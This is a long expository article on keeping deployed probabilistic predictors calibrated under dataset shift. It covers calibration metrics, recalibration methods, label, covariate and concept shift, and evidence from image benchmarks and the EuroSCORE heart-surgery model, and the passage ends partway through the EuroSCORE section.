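# Keeping deployed predictors calibrated when the data change after training

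## What calibration means and what can change after training

A probabilistic predictor is a trained model that takes the known facts of a case (its inputs) and returns a probability for some outcome, such as rain tomorrow or a heart attack within ten years. The predictor is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, rain should fall on about 30% of the days to which it gives a 30% chance of rain. Developers usually check calibration on data that resemble the training data, then use the predictor on later cases, often from other places, which may differ. If a hospital adopts a new treatment or a disease becomes rarer, the probabilities can stop matching the frequencies even though the model has not changed. Keeping a deployed predictor calibrated means detecting and correcting this mismatch, and the right correction depends on what changed.

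The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting and is older than machine learning. *Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), reprints a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck sorted 123 forecasts by their stated chance of rain and counted how often it rained. In the group between 40% and 49%, rain fell on 8 of 15 occasions, or 53%, so those forecasts were somewhat low. Such a check needs many forecasts, because a single dry day after an 80% forecast doesn't show that the forecast was miscalibrated.

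Formally, let $X$ be the inputs, $Y$ the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) and $f$ the predictor. Then $f$ is calibrated if, for every probability $s$ that it states,

$$P(Y=1 \mid f(X)=s) = s.$$

The $P$ in this formula is a particular distribution of cases, and the definition is empty until someone says which. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, point out that a classifier calibrated for one sample cannot, in general, also be calibrated for a second sample in which the outcome is more or less common. (With more than two possible outcomes there are several definitions. The weakest in common use checks only the probability given to the most likely one.)

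### Acting on a threshold

Suppose a doctor treats every patient whose risk reaches some threshold. Treating a patient who would have stayed well incurs a loss of $C_{FP}$, and not treating a patient who then falls ill incurs a loss of $C_{FN}$. At a true risk of $p$, the expected loss is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ with treatment and $p\,C_{FN}$ without it, so treatment is better once $p$ exceeds $C_{FP}/(C_{FP}+C_{FN})$. If a missed case is four times as bad as a needless treatment, the threshold is 0.2. This threshold applies to the true risk, but the doctor has only the stated risk. If patients with a stated risk of 20% fall ill 10% of the time, the doctor treats people for whom treatment does more harm than good on average.

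*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes an external study that compared two models of ten-year cardiovascular disease risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, while NICE Framingham, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

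The two models were almost equally good at ranking patients. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the event received a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who does not. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771, and NICE Framingham, the model that would have overtreated, had a slightly higher AUC of 0.776. This can happen because the AUC depends only on the order of the risks, so halving every stated risk would not change it.

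Calibration is also distinct from accuracy. As Lane (2025) observes in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, a classifier that is 70% confident about each of ten cases and gets seven right is perfectly calibrated on those ten. It is still wrong three times. The extreme case is a forecaster who knows only the base rate, the overall frequency of the outcome. In a town where it rains on a quarter of days, someone who says "25%" every morning is calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. Calibration alone is therefore a poor goal. Users want a predictor that is calibrated and also separates cases as well as the inputs allow.

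### Measuring calibration

Lane counts 82 major metrics of calibration. A handful do most of the work.

The reliability diagram is Hallenbeck's table as a graph. The analyst sorts predictions into bins by stated probability and plots the observed frequency in each bin against the mean stated probability there. A calibrated predictor gives points near the diagonal, and points below it mean that the stated risks are too high. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the picture into one number, the average gap weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

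$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\bar y_m-\bar p_m\bigr|.$$

Here $n_m$ of the $n$ cases fall in bin $m$, with observed frequency $\bar y_m$ and mean stated probability $\bar p_m$.

ECE depends heavily on how the cases are binned. In a toy example with 30 cases, Silva Filho and colleagues get an ECE of about 0.19 using five bins of equal width. With a single bin, the ECE is only 0.09, because overestimates and underestimates cancel. With a separate bin for each of the 12 distinct stated probabilities, it is 0.24. Splitting a bin can never lower the ECE, and in small samples much of the increase is noise. ECE values computed with different bins are therefore not comparable. Worse, the base-rate forecaster gets a perfect ECE of 0.

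Proper scoring rules close that loophole. They score each prediction against its own outcome, without bins, and their expected loss is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability. The Brier score is the mean squared error,

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\hat p_i-y_i)^2,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the stated probability for case $i$. If the true probability is $q$ and the forecaster states $s$, the expected score is $(s-q)^2+q(1-q)$, which is smallest at $s=q$. Log loss has the same property:

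$$\mathrm{LL}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl[y_i\log\hat p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-\hat p_i)\bigr].$$

It is much harsher on confident errors. A single event to which the predictor gave probability zero makes the loss infinite.

A proper score mixes calibration with everything else, but it can be taken apart. Write $C$ for the actual frequency of the outcome among cases that receive the same stated probability $S$. Then

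$$E[(S-Y)^2]=\underbrace{E[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}}+\underbrace{E[C(1-C)]}_{\text{refinement loss}}.$$

Refinement loss arises when a predictor gives the same probability to cases that turn out differently. Correcting the stated probabilities can bring calibration loss to zero but cannot lower refinement loss. With a base rate of $\pi$, refinement loss equals $\pi(1-\pi)-\mathrm{Var}(C)$, so it shrinks as the predictor separates cases into groups with different outcome frequencies. A forecaster that gives every case the base rate has a Brier score of $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 0.09 for an outcome that occurs 10% of the time. If the outcome becomes half as common and the forecaster switches to the new base rate, its score falls to 0.0475. Someone who watches only the Brier score after deployment could mistake this drop for an improvement in skill.

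Medical statisticians prefer measures that show the direction of an error. The observed-to-expected ratio divides the number of events by the sum of the stated probabilities, and its target is 1. For EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of death in heart surgery, predicted mortality came to be more than double the observed figure, according to Bedford, Redfern and colleagues (2024), in *Perioperative risk scores*, which puts the ratio below 0.5. The calibration intercept $\alpha$ and slope $\beta$ come from a regression of outcomes on predictions,

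$$\operatorname{logit}P(Y=1)=\alpha+\beta\,\operatorname{logit}(\hat p),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

with targets of 0 and 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.63, events with a stated risk of 90% happen 80% of the time, and those with a stated risk of 10% happen 20% of the time. (The figure of 0.63 is real: Van Calster and colleagues report it for a model of coronary artery disease that researchers tested on patients in Innsbruck.) The intercept needs more care. Analysts who want it to show whether risks are too high on average hold the slope at 1, and a negative value then means overestimation. If both numbers vary freely, the intercept describes the error at a stated risk of 50%, where there may be hardly any patients.

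Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration: correct on average, correct in intercept and slope, correct at each stated risk (the definition above), and correct for every combination of inputs, which they consider utopian. A model can meet one level without meeting the next. For a precise curve at the third level, they cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without.

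### Recalibration maps

A developer can sometimes correct a badly calibrated predictor without retraining it. Recalibration keeps the model unchanged and adjusts its output with a function fitted on held-out cases with known outcomes.

Platt scaling uses a logistic curve to turn the model's raw score $z$ into a probability $\hat q=1/(1+e^{-(az+b)})$, with $a$ and $b$ chosen to minimise log loss. John Platt devised it for support vector machines, classifiers whose scores are distances from a boundary rather than probabilities. If $z$ is the logit of a stated probability, this is the same regression that gives the calibration intercept and slope, so a single fit both measures the miscalibration and corrects it.

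Temperature scaling has a single parameter. A neural network classifier produces one raw score $z_k$ for each class, and the map divides them all by a temperature $T$ before converting them to probabilities:

$$\hat q_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A $T$ above 1 makes the predictions less extreme. The most likely class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. With two classes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with $b=0$, so a predicted probability of 50% remains 50% at any temperature. Temperature scaling can correct overconfidence, but it cannot lower all the predicted risks when the outcome has become rarer.

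Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular curve. It finds the non-decreasing step function $g$ that minimises $\sum_i(g(\hat p_i)-y_i)^2$. The procedure sorts cases by stated probability and starts with each outcome as its own step. Wherever a step is higher than the next, it merges the two into one step at the average of their outcomes, and it repeats this until no such pair remains. The result can follow any rising shape, but it can also overfit a small sample. Its lowest and highest steps may be exactly 0 and 1, with the consequences for log loss described above.

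These maps work well on familiar data. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 classes from 16.5% to 1.3%, and isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. Networks of that period were severely overconfident, but Lane cites later work in which recent models, especially those without convolutions (the local image filters of the older networks), were among the best calibrated. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test data all come from one distribution, and that assumption still matters. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) also fits the temperature on a held-out part of the training data. Any such map reflects how often the outcome occurred at each score in one set of cases, and the same score may deserve a different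 probability in another set.

### What can change in the data

Let $P$ now stand for the training distribution and $Q$ for the deployment distribution. Any joint distribution of inputs and outcomes factors in two ways, $P(X,Y)=P(Y\mid X)\,P(X)=P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)$. The standard classification of shifts, which González and colleagues set out, depends on which of these factors stays the same between $P$ and $Q$.

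| Shift | What stays fixed | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(Y\mid X)$ | $P(X)$ | A classifier of product reviews starts to receive more reviews of electronics and fewer of books |
| Label shift | $P(X\mid Y)$ | $P(Y)$ | Influenza becomes more common, with the same symptoms as before |
| Concept shift | Neither conditional distribution | $P(Y\mid X)$, by more than a new base rate explains | A new operation lowers the risk for elderly patients only |

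Covariate shift and label shift can both be described by the importance weight, the ratio of a case's frequency in deployment to its frequency in training. The weight depends only on the inputs under covariate shift and only on the outcome under label shift. In *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, Tasche (2026) studies shifts whose weight is a product $h(x)\,g(y)$ and shows that each amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. The weight exists only if every kind of case that occurs in deployment could also have occurred in training. Tasche calls this a rather strong assumption, and a new disease would violate it.

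Label shift causes the most confusion, because the probability of influenza given the symptoms changes even though influenza causes the same symptoms as before. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the outcome given the inputs are proportional to the overall odds of the outcome. If the base rate falls from 50% to 10%, the overall odds fall from 1 to 1/9, and a patient whose symptoms used to mean an 80% chance of influenza now has a 31% chance. The probabilities given the inputs stay the same only when the inputs fully determine the outcome. They are then all 0 or 1, and the same change fits the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift.

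A new base rate does not prove that label shift has occurred. If a hospital begins to admit older patients, its death rate rises through covariate shift even when the risk at each age is constant. Covariate shift does not change the quantity that the predictor estimates, as label and concept shift do, but it can still expose errors in regions where training data were sparse.

Changes can also be sudden, gradual or seasonal. In 2017 Twitter doubled its limit from 140 to 280 characters, and any model that read tweets received longer texts almost at once. After a sudden change like this, even last month's data may mislead. EuroSCORE's calibration worsened gradually as patients and surgical practice moved away from those in its development data. When change is this slow, recent cases are a fair guide to the present. Winter infections return every year, so old data that a developer discards in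 July would be useful again in December.

The effect of such changes on calibration depends on whether anyone updates the predictor. A frozen predictor always gives the same probability for the same inputs, so any loss of calibration comes from the data. An updated predictor's parameters or recalibration map change as new outcomes arrive, so its calibration also depends on the updating rule. Much clinical practice lies in between, with a fixed model that its developers occasionally replace, as they replaced EuroSCORE with EuroSCORE II. Bedford and colleagues favour continuous updating but expect it to be hard in practice, since it would need something like a live feed from the hospital's records. Even a live feed would be slow for some predictions, such as ten-year cardiovascular risk, because it takes a decade to confirm that a patient stayed well.

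## Why a change in the data breaks calibration

Suppose that a frozen predictor was perfectly calibrated on the training distribution $P$. Among the training cases to which it gave a probability of $s$, the outcome occurred in a fraction $s$. In deployment, under $Q$, the outcome may occur in a different fraction, $s'$, of the cases given that same probability, which makes the predictor miscalibrated. Under label shift, a short formula gives $s'$. Under covariate shift, $s'$ depends on which cases share the probability $s$, and under concept shift, the old data cannot determine it.

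### A new base rate

The stated probability $S=f(X)$ depends only on the inputs, so under label shift its distribution stays the same among cases with the outcome, and also among cases without it. Let $\pi$ be the old base rate and $\pi'$ the new one. On the old data, Bayes' rule in odds form gives

$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid S=s)}{P(Y=0\mid S=s)}=\frac{P(S=s\mid Y=1)}{P(S=s\mid Y=0)}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

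The left side equals $s/(1-s)$, because the predictor was calibrated. The same equation holds in deployment with $s'/(1-s')$ on the left and $\pi'$ in place of $\pi$, while the middle ratio keeps its value. Dividing one equation by the other removes that ratio:

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'}=\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

The true odds are the stated odds times the ratio of the new to the old base-rate odds.

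If the base rate rises from 10% to 20%, its odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. Cases with a stated probability of 30% have stated odds of 0.43. Multiplying by 2.25 gives true odds of 0.96, so the outcome now occurs in 49% of these cases. Among cases given 5%, it occurs in about 10.6%. The gap is widest at a stated 40%, where the true figure is 60%, and narrows at higher probabilities. At a stated 80%, the true figure is 90%.

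Small probabilities roughly double along with the base rate, but doubling all of them would turn 60% into 120%. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, notes that the odds formula is popular in credit risk because it avoids this problem. He credits it to a 2002 paper by Saerens and colleagues, though statisticians knew the special case for logistic regression by 1979. On the logit scale the formula adds the same constant, $\log 2.25\approx 0.81$, to every prediction, so the calibration slope stays at 1 and the intercept moves from 0 to 0.81. With several classes, according to *Shift Happens* (2021), the equivalent rule multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one and rescales the results to sum to 1. (Estimating the new frequencies is a separate problem.)

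A better model would not have helped. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out that even a predictor that gives the exact conditional probability on the old data needs the correction.

The frozen predictor does respond a little to the new base rate. More of the incoming cases resemble those that had the outcome in the past, so the average stated probability rises from $\pi$ to

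$$\pi+(\pi'-\pi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{\pi(1-\pi)},$$

where the variance is that of the stated probabilities on the old data. The fraction is 0 for a forecaster who always gives the base rate and 1 for one who is always certain and right. If it is 0.2, the average prediction creeps up from 10% to 12% while the outcome's frequency doubles to 20%.

Label shift breaks calibration without changing the AUC, which depends only on how the scores are distributed within each outcome. A change in AUC would therefore rule out pure label shift, as Tasche points out. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves that sensitivity and specificity (the shares of cases with and without the outcome that fall on the correct side of a threshold) also stay the same under label shift. A hospital that tracks only these measures would see no change.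 Yet if its doctors mean to treat patients whose risk is at least 20%, they should now treat those with a stated risk of at least 10%. If they keep using a stated 20%, patients with stated risks between 10% and 20% go untreated, although their true risks are between 20% and 36%.

### A new mix of inputs

Two equally common groups of patients can illustrate the effect of covariate shift. One group has a risk of 10% and the other has a risk of 50%. A predictor that gives everyone 30% is calibrated, and so is one that gives 10% to the first group and 50% to the second.

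Now let the second group grow to 80% of patients. The predictor that gives everyone 30% meets an observed rate of $0.2\times 10\%+0.8\times 50\%=42\%$, so it is 12 points too low. The predictor that separates the groups is still calibrated, and would be at any other mix. (A developer who knew the new mix could recover the 42% by reweighting the old cases.)

The AUC of the predictor that separates the groups falls from 0.74 to 0.63, although its probabilities are all still correct. It falls because most patients now belong to the same group, and the predictor gives all of them the same risk. Someone who used the AUC as an overall measure of model quality would therefore flag this predictor and miss the miscalibrated one, whose AUC stays at 0.5.

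The general rule follows from writing $p(x)$ for the true risk at inputs $x$. In deployment, the frequency of the outcome among cases with stated probability $s$ is the average true risk of those cases:

$$s'=E_Q[\,p(X)\mid f(X)=s\,].$$

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) states the consequence as a theorem: the frequencies carry over if and only if this average is the same under $P$ and $Q$ at every score. A shift can therefore break calibration by changing the mix of cases that share a score but differ in true risk. Changing only how common each score is does no harm. In one of the paper's examples, the inputs follow a bell curve whose centre moves from −0.5 to 0.5, while the score and the true probability are both symmetric around zero. Cases at −1 and 1 have the same score and the same risk, so it makes no difference which of them is more common. The score at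 both points is 75% and the true probability is 50%, before and after the shift, so meeting the condition preserves existing errors as well as calibration.

An ordinary fitted model usually gives similar probabilities to some cases whose true risks differ. In *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, Pampari and Ermon (2020) generated two sets of synthetic points with the same relation between input and outcome but a different spread of inputs. They fitted a small neural network to the first set and recalibrated it on that set with isotonic regression. Among old points with predicted probabilities between 70% and 80%, the outcome occurred 70–80% of the time. Among new points in the same band, it occurred nearly 100% of the time. By the rule above, the band must have contained points with very different true risks, and the new points in it must have been mostly the riskier ones. Their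 reliability diagram also shows that recalibrating on old data can leave a model less calibrated on the new data than not recalibrating at all. A network that had learned the true relation would have stayed calibrated on both sets.

Van Amsterdam proposes a way to guess whether a model's calibration or its AUC will stay stable when the model moves to another clinic. A prognostic model usually predicts a later effect from its causes, such as a heart attack from age and cholesterol, and moving it changes the mix of causes. A diagnostic model predicts a cause from its effects, and moving it changes how common the disease is. Prognostic models should therefore keep their calibration while their AUC varies, and diagnostic models should do the reverse.

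However, the claim about prognostic models requires more than calibration. The proof assumes that the model gives the exact risk for every combination of inputs. The predictor that gives everyone 30% is calibrated under the paper's definition, but it still fails. The evidence is also limited. In data from a review of cardiovascular models, the variance of the relative change in AUC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, which fits the theory. But only 16 of the 1,170 validation studies concerned diagnostic models, and the review had no numerical measure of calibration, so the data could not test the prediction about calibration, which is the more important half.

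Calibration on average is weaker than predicting the true conditional probability, and a developer who has checked only average calibration has no protection against a change in the mix. Multicalibration falls between the two, requiring a predictor to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups as well as overall. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) recounts a result by Kim and colleagues that such a predictor stays calibrated under covariate shift if the collection of groups is rich enough. The predictor that gives everyone 30% would not be multicalibrated, since it is 20 points off in both groups.

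How rich the collection must be depends on the shift. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives a bound for predicted quantiles, the values that an outcome should stay below with a given frequency. Suppose that the shift multiplies the frequency of each kind of case by a factor proportional to $h(x)$, where $h$ is in the collection, and that the average error weighted by $h$ was below $\alpha$ on the old data. Then the error on the new data is below $\alpha/E_P[h(X)]$. This guarantee is weakest for shifts towards cases that used to be rare. For example, if a group that made up 5% of the old cases makes up all of the new ones, the bound is $20\alpha$.

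### A new relation between inputs and outcome

Before the new operation, which lowers the risk for elderly patients only, a model correctly predicted a 20% risk for both elderly patients with mild disease and younger patients with severe disease. The operation halves the risk for the elderly patients to 10%. If the two groups are equally common, the outcome now occurs in 15% of the cases where the model predicts 20%.

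A recalibration map takes only the stated probability as input, so it can do no better than replace 20% with 15%. This restores calibration, but 15% is wrong for every one of these patients, and calibration will fail again as soon as the mix of ages changes. Unlike under label shift, ranking also gets worse, because the elderly patients have a lower risk than the younger ones but receive the same score.

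The change cannot be detected from the inputs alone, because the ages and diagnoses in this year's records may look exactly like last year's. If two hospitals had identical patients but only one had adopted the operation, they would have the same input data but need different predictions.

Changes in behaviour work in the same way when the behaviour is not one of the model's inputs. Suppose that 40% of middle-aged men smoke, and that the ten-year risk of heart disease is 15% for smokers and 5% for the rest. A model without a variable for smoking learns a risk of 9%. If the share of smokers later falls to 10%, the true risk falls to 6%, even though the men's recorded inputs are the same and smoking is as dangerous as before. If smoking had been an input, the change would have been a covariate shift, and the model would have stayed calibrated because it had learned both risks. The type of shift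 therefore depends partly on the model's inputs. Van Amsterdam likewise warns that shifts in omitted variables can cause miscalibration. Where the new setting acts directly on the outcome, as the operation does, he concludes that neither calibration nor AUC can be predicted from the old data.

### Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs

Deployed predictors also receive inputs of kinds that hardly occurred in training. Training a network lowers its loss on the training cases but constrains its output little on other inputs, so its confidence there could in principle be too high or too low. In neural network classifiers, it tends to be too high.

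One cause is that degraded inputs carry less evidence than the training inputs did, but the frozen network gives them the same weight. Suppose that two classes are equally common and that a sensor reading follows a normal distribution with variance $v$, centred on $m$ in one class and on $-m$ in the other. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the first class at a reading of $x$ are $2mx/v$, so a predictor that has learned this formula gives exact probabilities. If the sensor then wears out and the variance doubles, the true log-odds fall to $mx/v$, half of what the predictor gives. Halving the log-odds takes the square root of the odds, so when the predictor gives 90%, or odds of 9, the true odds are $\sqrt9=3$ and the true probability is 75%.

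In *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, Bahi (2026) derives the same effect for a simple linear network whose predictions combine the features of linked items. Extra noise in the features can make that model overconfident but never underconfident. (Bahi calls this covariate shift. In the terms used here it is concept shift, because the noise changes the probability of the outcome given the observed inputs.) Cleaner inputs would have the opposite effect, but inputs probably degrade, through blur, wear or bad light, more often than they improve.

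The other cause is the shape of the function that a network computes. Many networks use the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence of such a network approaches 100% as the input moves farther from the training data in almost any direction.

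The proof is short. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many convex regions, and within each region the raw score of every class is a linear function of the input. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the point $\alpha x$ eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on the score of class $k$ is

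$$z_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,v_k^\top x+a_k,$$

with $v_k$ and $a_k$ fixed. The class with the largest $v_k^\top x$ leads each of the others by a margin that grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the conversion from scores to probabilities turns an unlimited margin into a probability of 1. The argument requires that no two classes have identical slopes $v_k$ in the region, which is a very mild condition. It does not require the training data to contain anything in that direction.

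Hein and colleagues also tested this. They took images of random noise and scaled up the pixel values until the network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was only 1.5 for a network that classified handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one that sorted small photographs into ten classes.

Valid images have bounded pixel values, so the theorem does not apply to them directly, but the photograph network was still overconfident on them. Its average confidence was 95% on its own test images and 80% on pictures of house numbers, which belonged to none of its ten classes. Training the network to give low confidence on noise lowered its average confidence on house numbers to 26%, but confidence stayed at 76% on photographs from a related collection with 100 other classes.

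By contrast, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found across eight image and text datasets that predictions drift towards the class frequencies of the training data as inputs become less familiar. The paper attributes this to the later layers of the network, whose weights respond mainly to the patterns that training inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals there, so the network's learned constants (its bias terms) dominate the output. On their own, these constants give close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. The pattern has exceptions, such as images deliberately altered to fool the network.

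The two findings are compatible because Hein and colleagues let the size of the input grow without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues studied rotated, noisy or restyled inputs of ordinary size. For a calibrated network to stay calibrated, its confidence must fall by as much as its accuracy. If confidence drops from 95% to 80% while accuracy drops from 95% to 60%, the network is overconfident by 20 points.

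The theorem may not apply to newer architectures. Many current language models use layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers within a layer to a standard mean and spread. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such step anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded however far the input is from the training data, while a broad class of networks without it can produce outputs of any size. The proof covers infinitely wide networks trained with squared error, but small experiments with ordinary networks gave consistent results. A bounded score can still be far too confident, because with two classes a difference of 7 between their scores already gives a probability of 99.9%.

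A temperature fitted on old data corrects neither cause. For the worn sensor, the right temperature was 1 before the change and is 2 afterwards, and no quantity of old data would reveal the 2. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, had already seen the error of temperature-scaled image classifiers grow with the size of the shift. In one of Bahi's tests on five real networks of linked items, a temperature from the old data raised the ECE from 14.5% to 20.6%, while one fitted to outcomes from the new data cut it to 2.2%. (In another of the five, the old temperature did just as well as the new one.)

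Any fixed temperature fails far enough from the training data. Dividing the scores by $T$ divides the leading class's margin by $T$, but the margin still grows without limit, so with a temperature of 2 the network reaches the same confidence about twice as far out. Closer in, a single temperature is a problem because it applies to familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. If half of the sensors are worn and half are new, a temperature of 2 corrects the confidence on readings from the worn ones but lowers a calibrated 90% on a reading from a new one to 75%.

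## How much calibration deployed models lose

Researchers have two ways to measure how much calibration a frozen predictor loses. Some corrupt the test data, for instance by blurring images, and record the calibration error at each level of corruption. Others follow an unchanged model for years as new cases arrive. The corruption experiments show how different methods respond to the same shift, but because the researchers choose the size of that shift, only the follow-up studies show how much calibration a model lost in use. The follow-up studies described below all come from hospitals.

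### Damaged images and scrambled advertising records

In their 2019 comparison, Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in 10 classes, and ImageNet, which has larger ones in 1,000 classes. The networks were convolutional, as most image classifiers were at the time. The researchers then altered the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at 5 intensities each, which gave 80 damaged versions of each test set. The correct labels stayed the same.

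The study compared an ordinary network with several methods meant to give better probabilities. These included temperature scaling, fitted on undamaged pictures, and an ensemble, which averaged the probabilities of ten networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Another method, dropout, averaged one network's predictions over many runs, with random parts of the network switched off in each.

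A third dataset held 37 million advertising records, and the task was to predict whether a user would click. The researchers replaced values in each record's 26 categorical features with random ones at increasing rates, which roughly imitates how categories appear and disappear over time.

The table gives the median ECE over the shifted versions of each dataset, with the upper quartile in brackets. The ordinary network's ECE was above 12.7% on half of the shifted versions of CIFAR-10 and above 28.8% on a quarter of them.

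| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7% (28.8%) | 10.2% (16.4%) | 9.7% (13.5%) |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% (18.0%) | 7.2% (12.9%) | 11.3% (14.9%) |
| Dropout | 3.4% (17.4%) | 4.3% (10.9%) | 8.5% (11.6%) |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% (11.0%) | 3.2% (5.3%) | 10.0% (14.1%) |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on the images, but it helped less as they became more heavily corrupted. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the median calibration error by about 60% and the upper quartile by less than 40%. On the advertising records it made calibration worse. That would happen if the network was slightly underconfident on the original records, because the fitted temperature would then be below 1 and make every prediction more extreme.

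The ensemble did best on heavily damaged images. Suppose that for a blurred animal, half of its networks give "cat" a probability of 90% and the other half give "dog" 90%. The average is then close to 50% for each, instead of the 90% that any single network would give. On a clear picture the predictions match and the average stays high, so averaging lowers confidence mainly where the networks' predictions differ. Size alone does not explain the gain, since networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or heavy damage. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks, which together need about five times as much computation as one.

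An ensemble cannot correct an error that all its members share. On the advertising records, the ensemble's expected calibration error (ECE) was no better than the ordinary network's, although its Brier score was better at most levels of shift. The Brier score worsened on these records mostly because of calibration loss rather than refinement loss.

Calibration is even harder when the correct answer is not among the classes the model was trained on. In another test, Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to sort DNA sequences into ten classes of bacteria, then mixed in sequences from 60 other classes. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time. Any confident answer for a sequence from a new class is wrong, so the classifier can do no better than spread its probability over the ten classes.

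In a similar test on text, a small network sorted messages from ten online discussion groups. When it received messages from ten other groups, temperature scaling hardly raised its uncertainty, and only the ensemble was consistently less certain than on familiar messages. This topic classifier is a poor guide to large language models, whose stated confidence about events after their training data ends is a different quantity and has to be measured separately.

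None of these percentages estimates the loss in ordinary use, because the medians give all 80 kinds of damage equal weight, from barely visible to severe. In practice, a factory camera may produce clear pictures for months and then only blurred ones. The comparison between methods is more informative than the absolute numbers.

### Newer image models

By 2021, some evidence suggested that newer designs lose less calibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compares 180 image models from 16 families, using similar damage to ImageNet pictures. Calibration generally got worse with damage, but more slowly in two families without convolutions, vision transformers (which use an architecture designed for language) and MLP-Mixers (which consist only of fully connected layers). The difference remained after temperature scaling. In the three best families, ECE also rose much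 less than the error rate, so confidence must have fallen almost as fast as accuracy.

Within most model families, the larger versions were slightly worse calibrated than the smaller ones on clean pictures but better calibrated on heavily damaged pictures. A developer who chose the model with the lowest ECE on clean pictures could therefore choose the one that loses more calibration when pictures are damaged.

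The amount of training data did not explain the differences between families. One convolutional model had an ECE of about 1.8% on clean images whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. The paper suggests that architecture matters more. This is plausible, but the families also differ in their training methods, so comparing finished models cannot fully separate the effects of architecture and training method.

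The study also used uncorrupted images, including drawings and cartoons of the same objects and photographs selected because an older network had misclassified them. Some models had no rival that was both more accurate and better calibrated on ordinary ImageNet, and the same was true of them on these images.

The later study compared different networks, whereas Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of adjusting or averaging much the same network. This may explain why the later result appears to contradict their finding that better calibration on familiar data does not usually carry over to shifted data. A fitted temperature can make a network look well calibrated on familiar data without changing anything it has learned. If a network is well calibrated because it has learned more useful features, there is more reason to expect the advantage to last.

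Some of the measured loss in any such test comes from how ECE is estimated. The estimated ECE of a perfectly calibrated model is above zero because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance, and this variation is largest when accuracy is near 50%. With 400 pictures in a bin, the standard deviation of the bin's accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/400}$, or 1.5 percentage points at an accuracy of 90% and 2.5 points at 50%. The average gap between accuracy and confidence is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the measured ECE of a perfectly calibrated model would rise from about 1.2% to 2.0% if its accuracy fell from 90% to 50%. This rise is far too small to explain the losses in the table above, but it could change the order of two well-calibrated models. The 2021 study's ranking of architectures may also not hold for current vision models, because even the newest models it tested are now old.

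### Ten years of heart surgery

EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of death in heart surgery, has one of the best-documented histories of calibration loss over time. It was developed from a database of 128 centres in eight European countries, according to the review *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

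At the start of that period, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died in hospital. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6% while mortality had fallen to 2.8%. The observed-to-expected ratio therefore fell from 0.73 to 0.37, or about 7% a year. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline.

The predictions rose because the patients' average age increased and more of them had recently had a heart attack. If the score had continued to overestimate risk by the same proportion as in 2001, about 5.6% of the patients at the end of the period would have died, but the actual death rate was half that.

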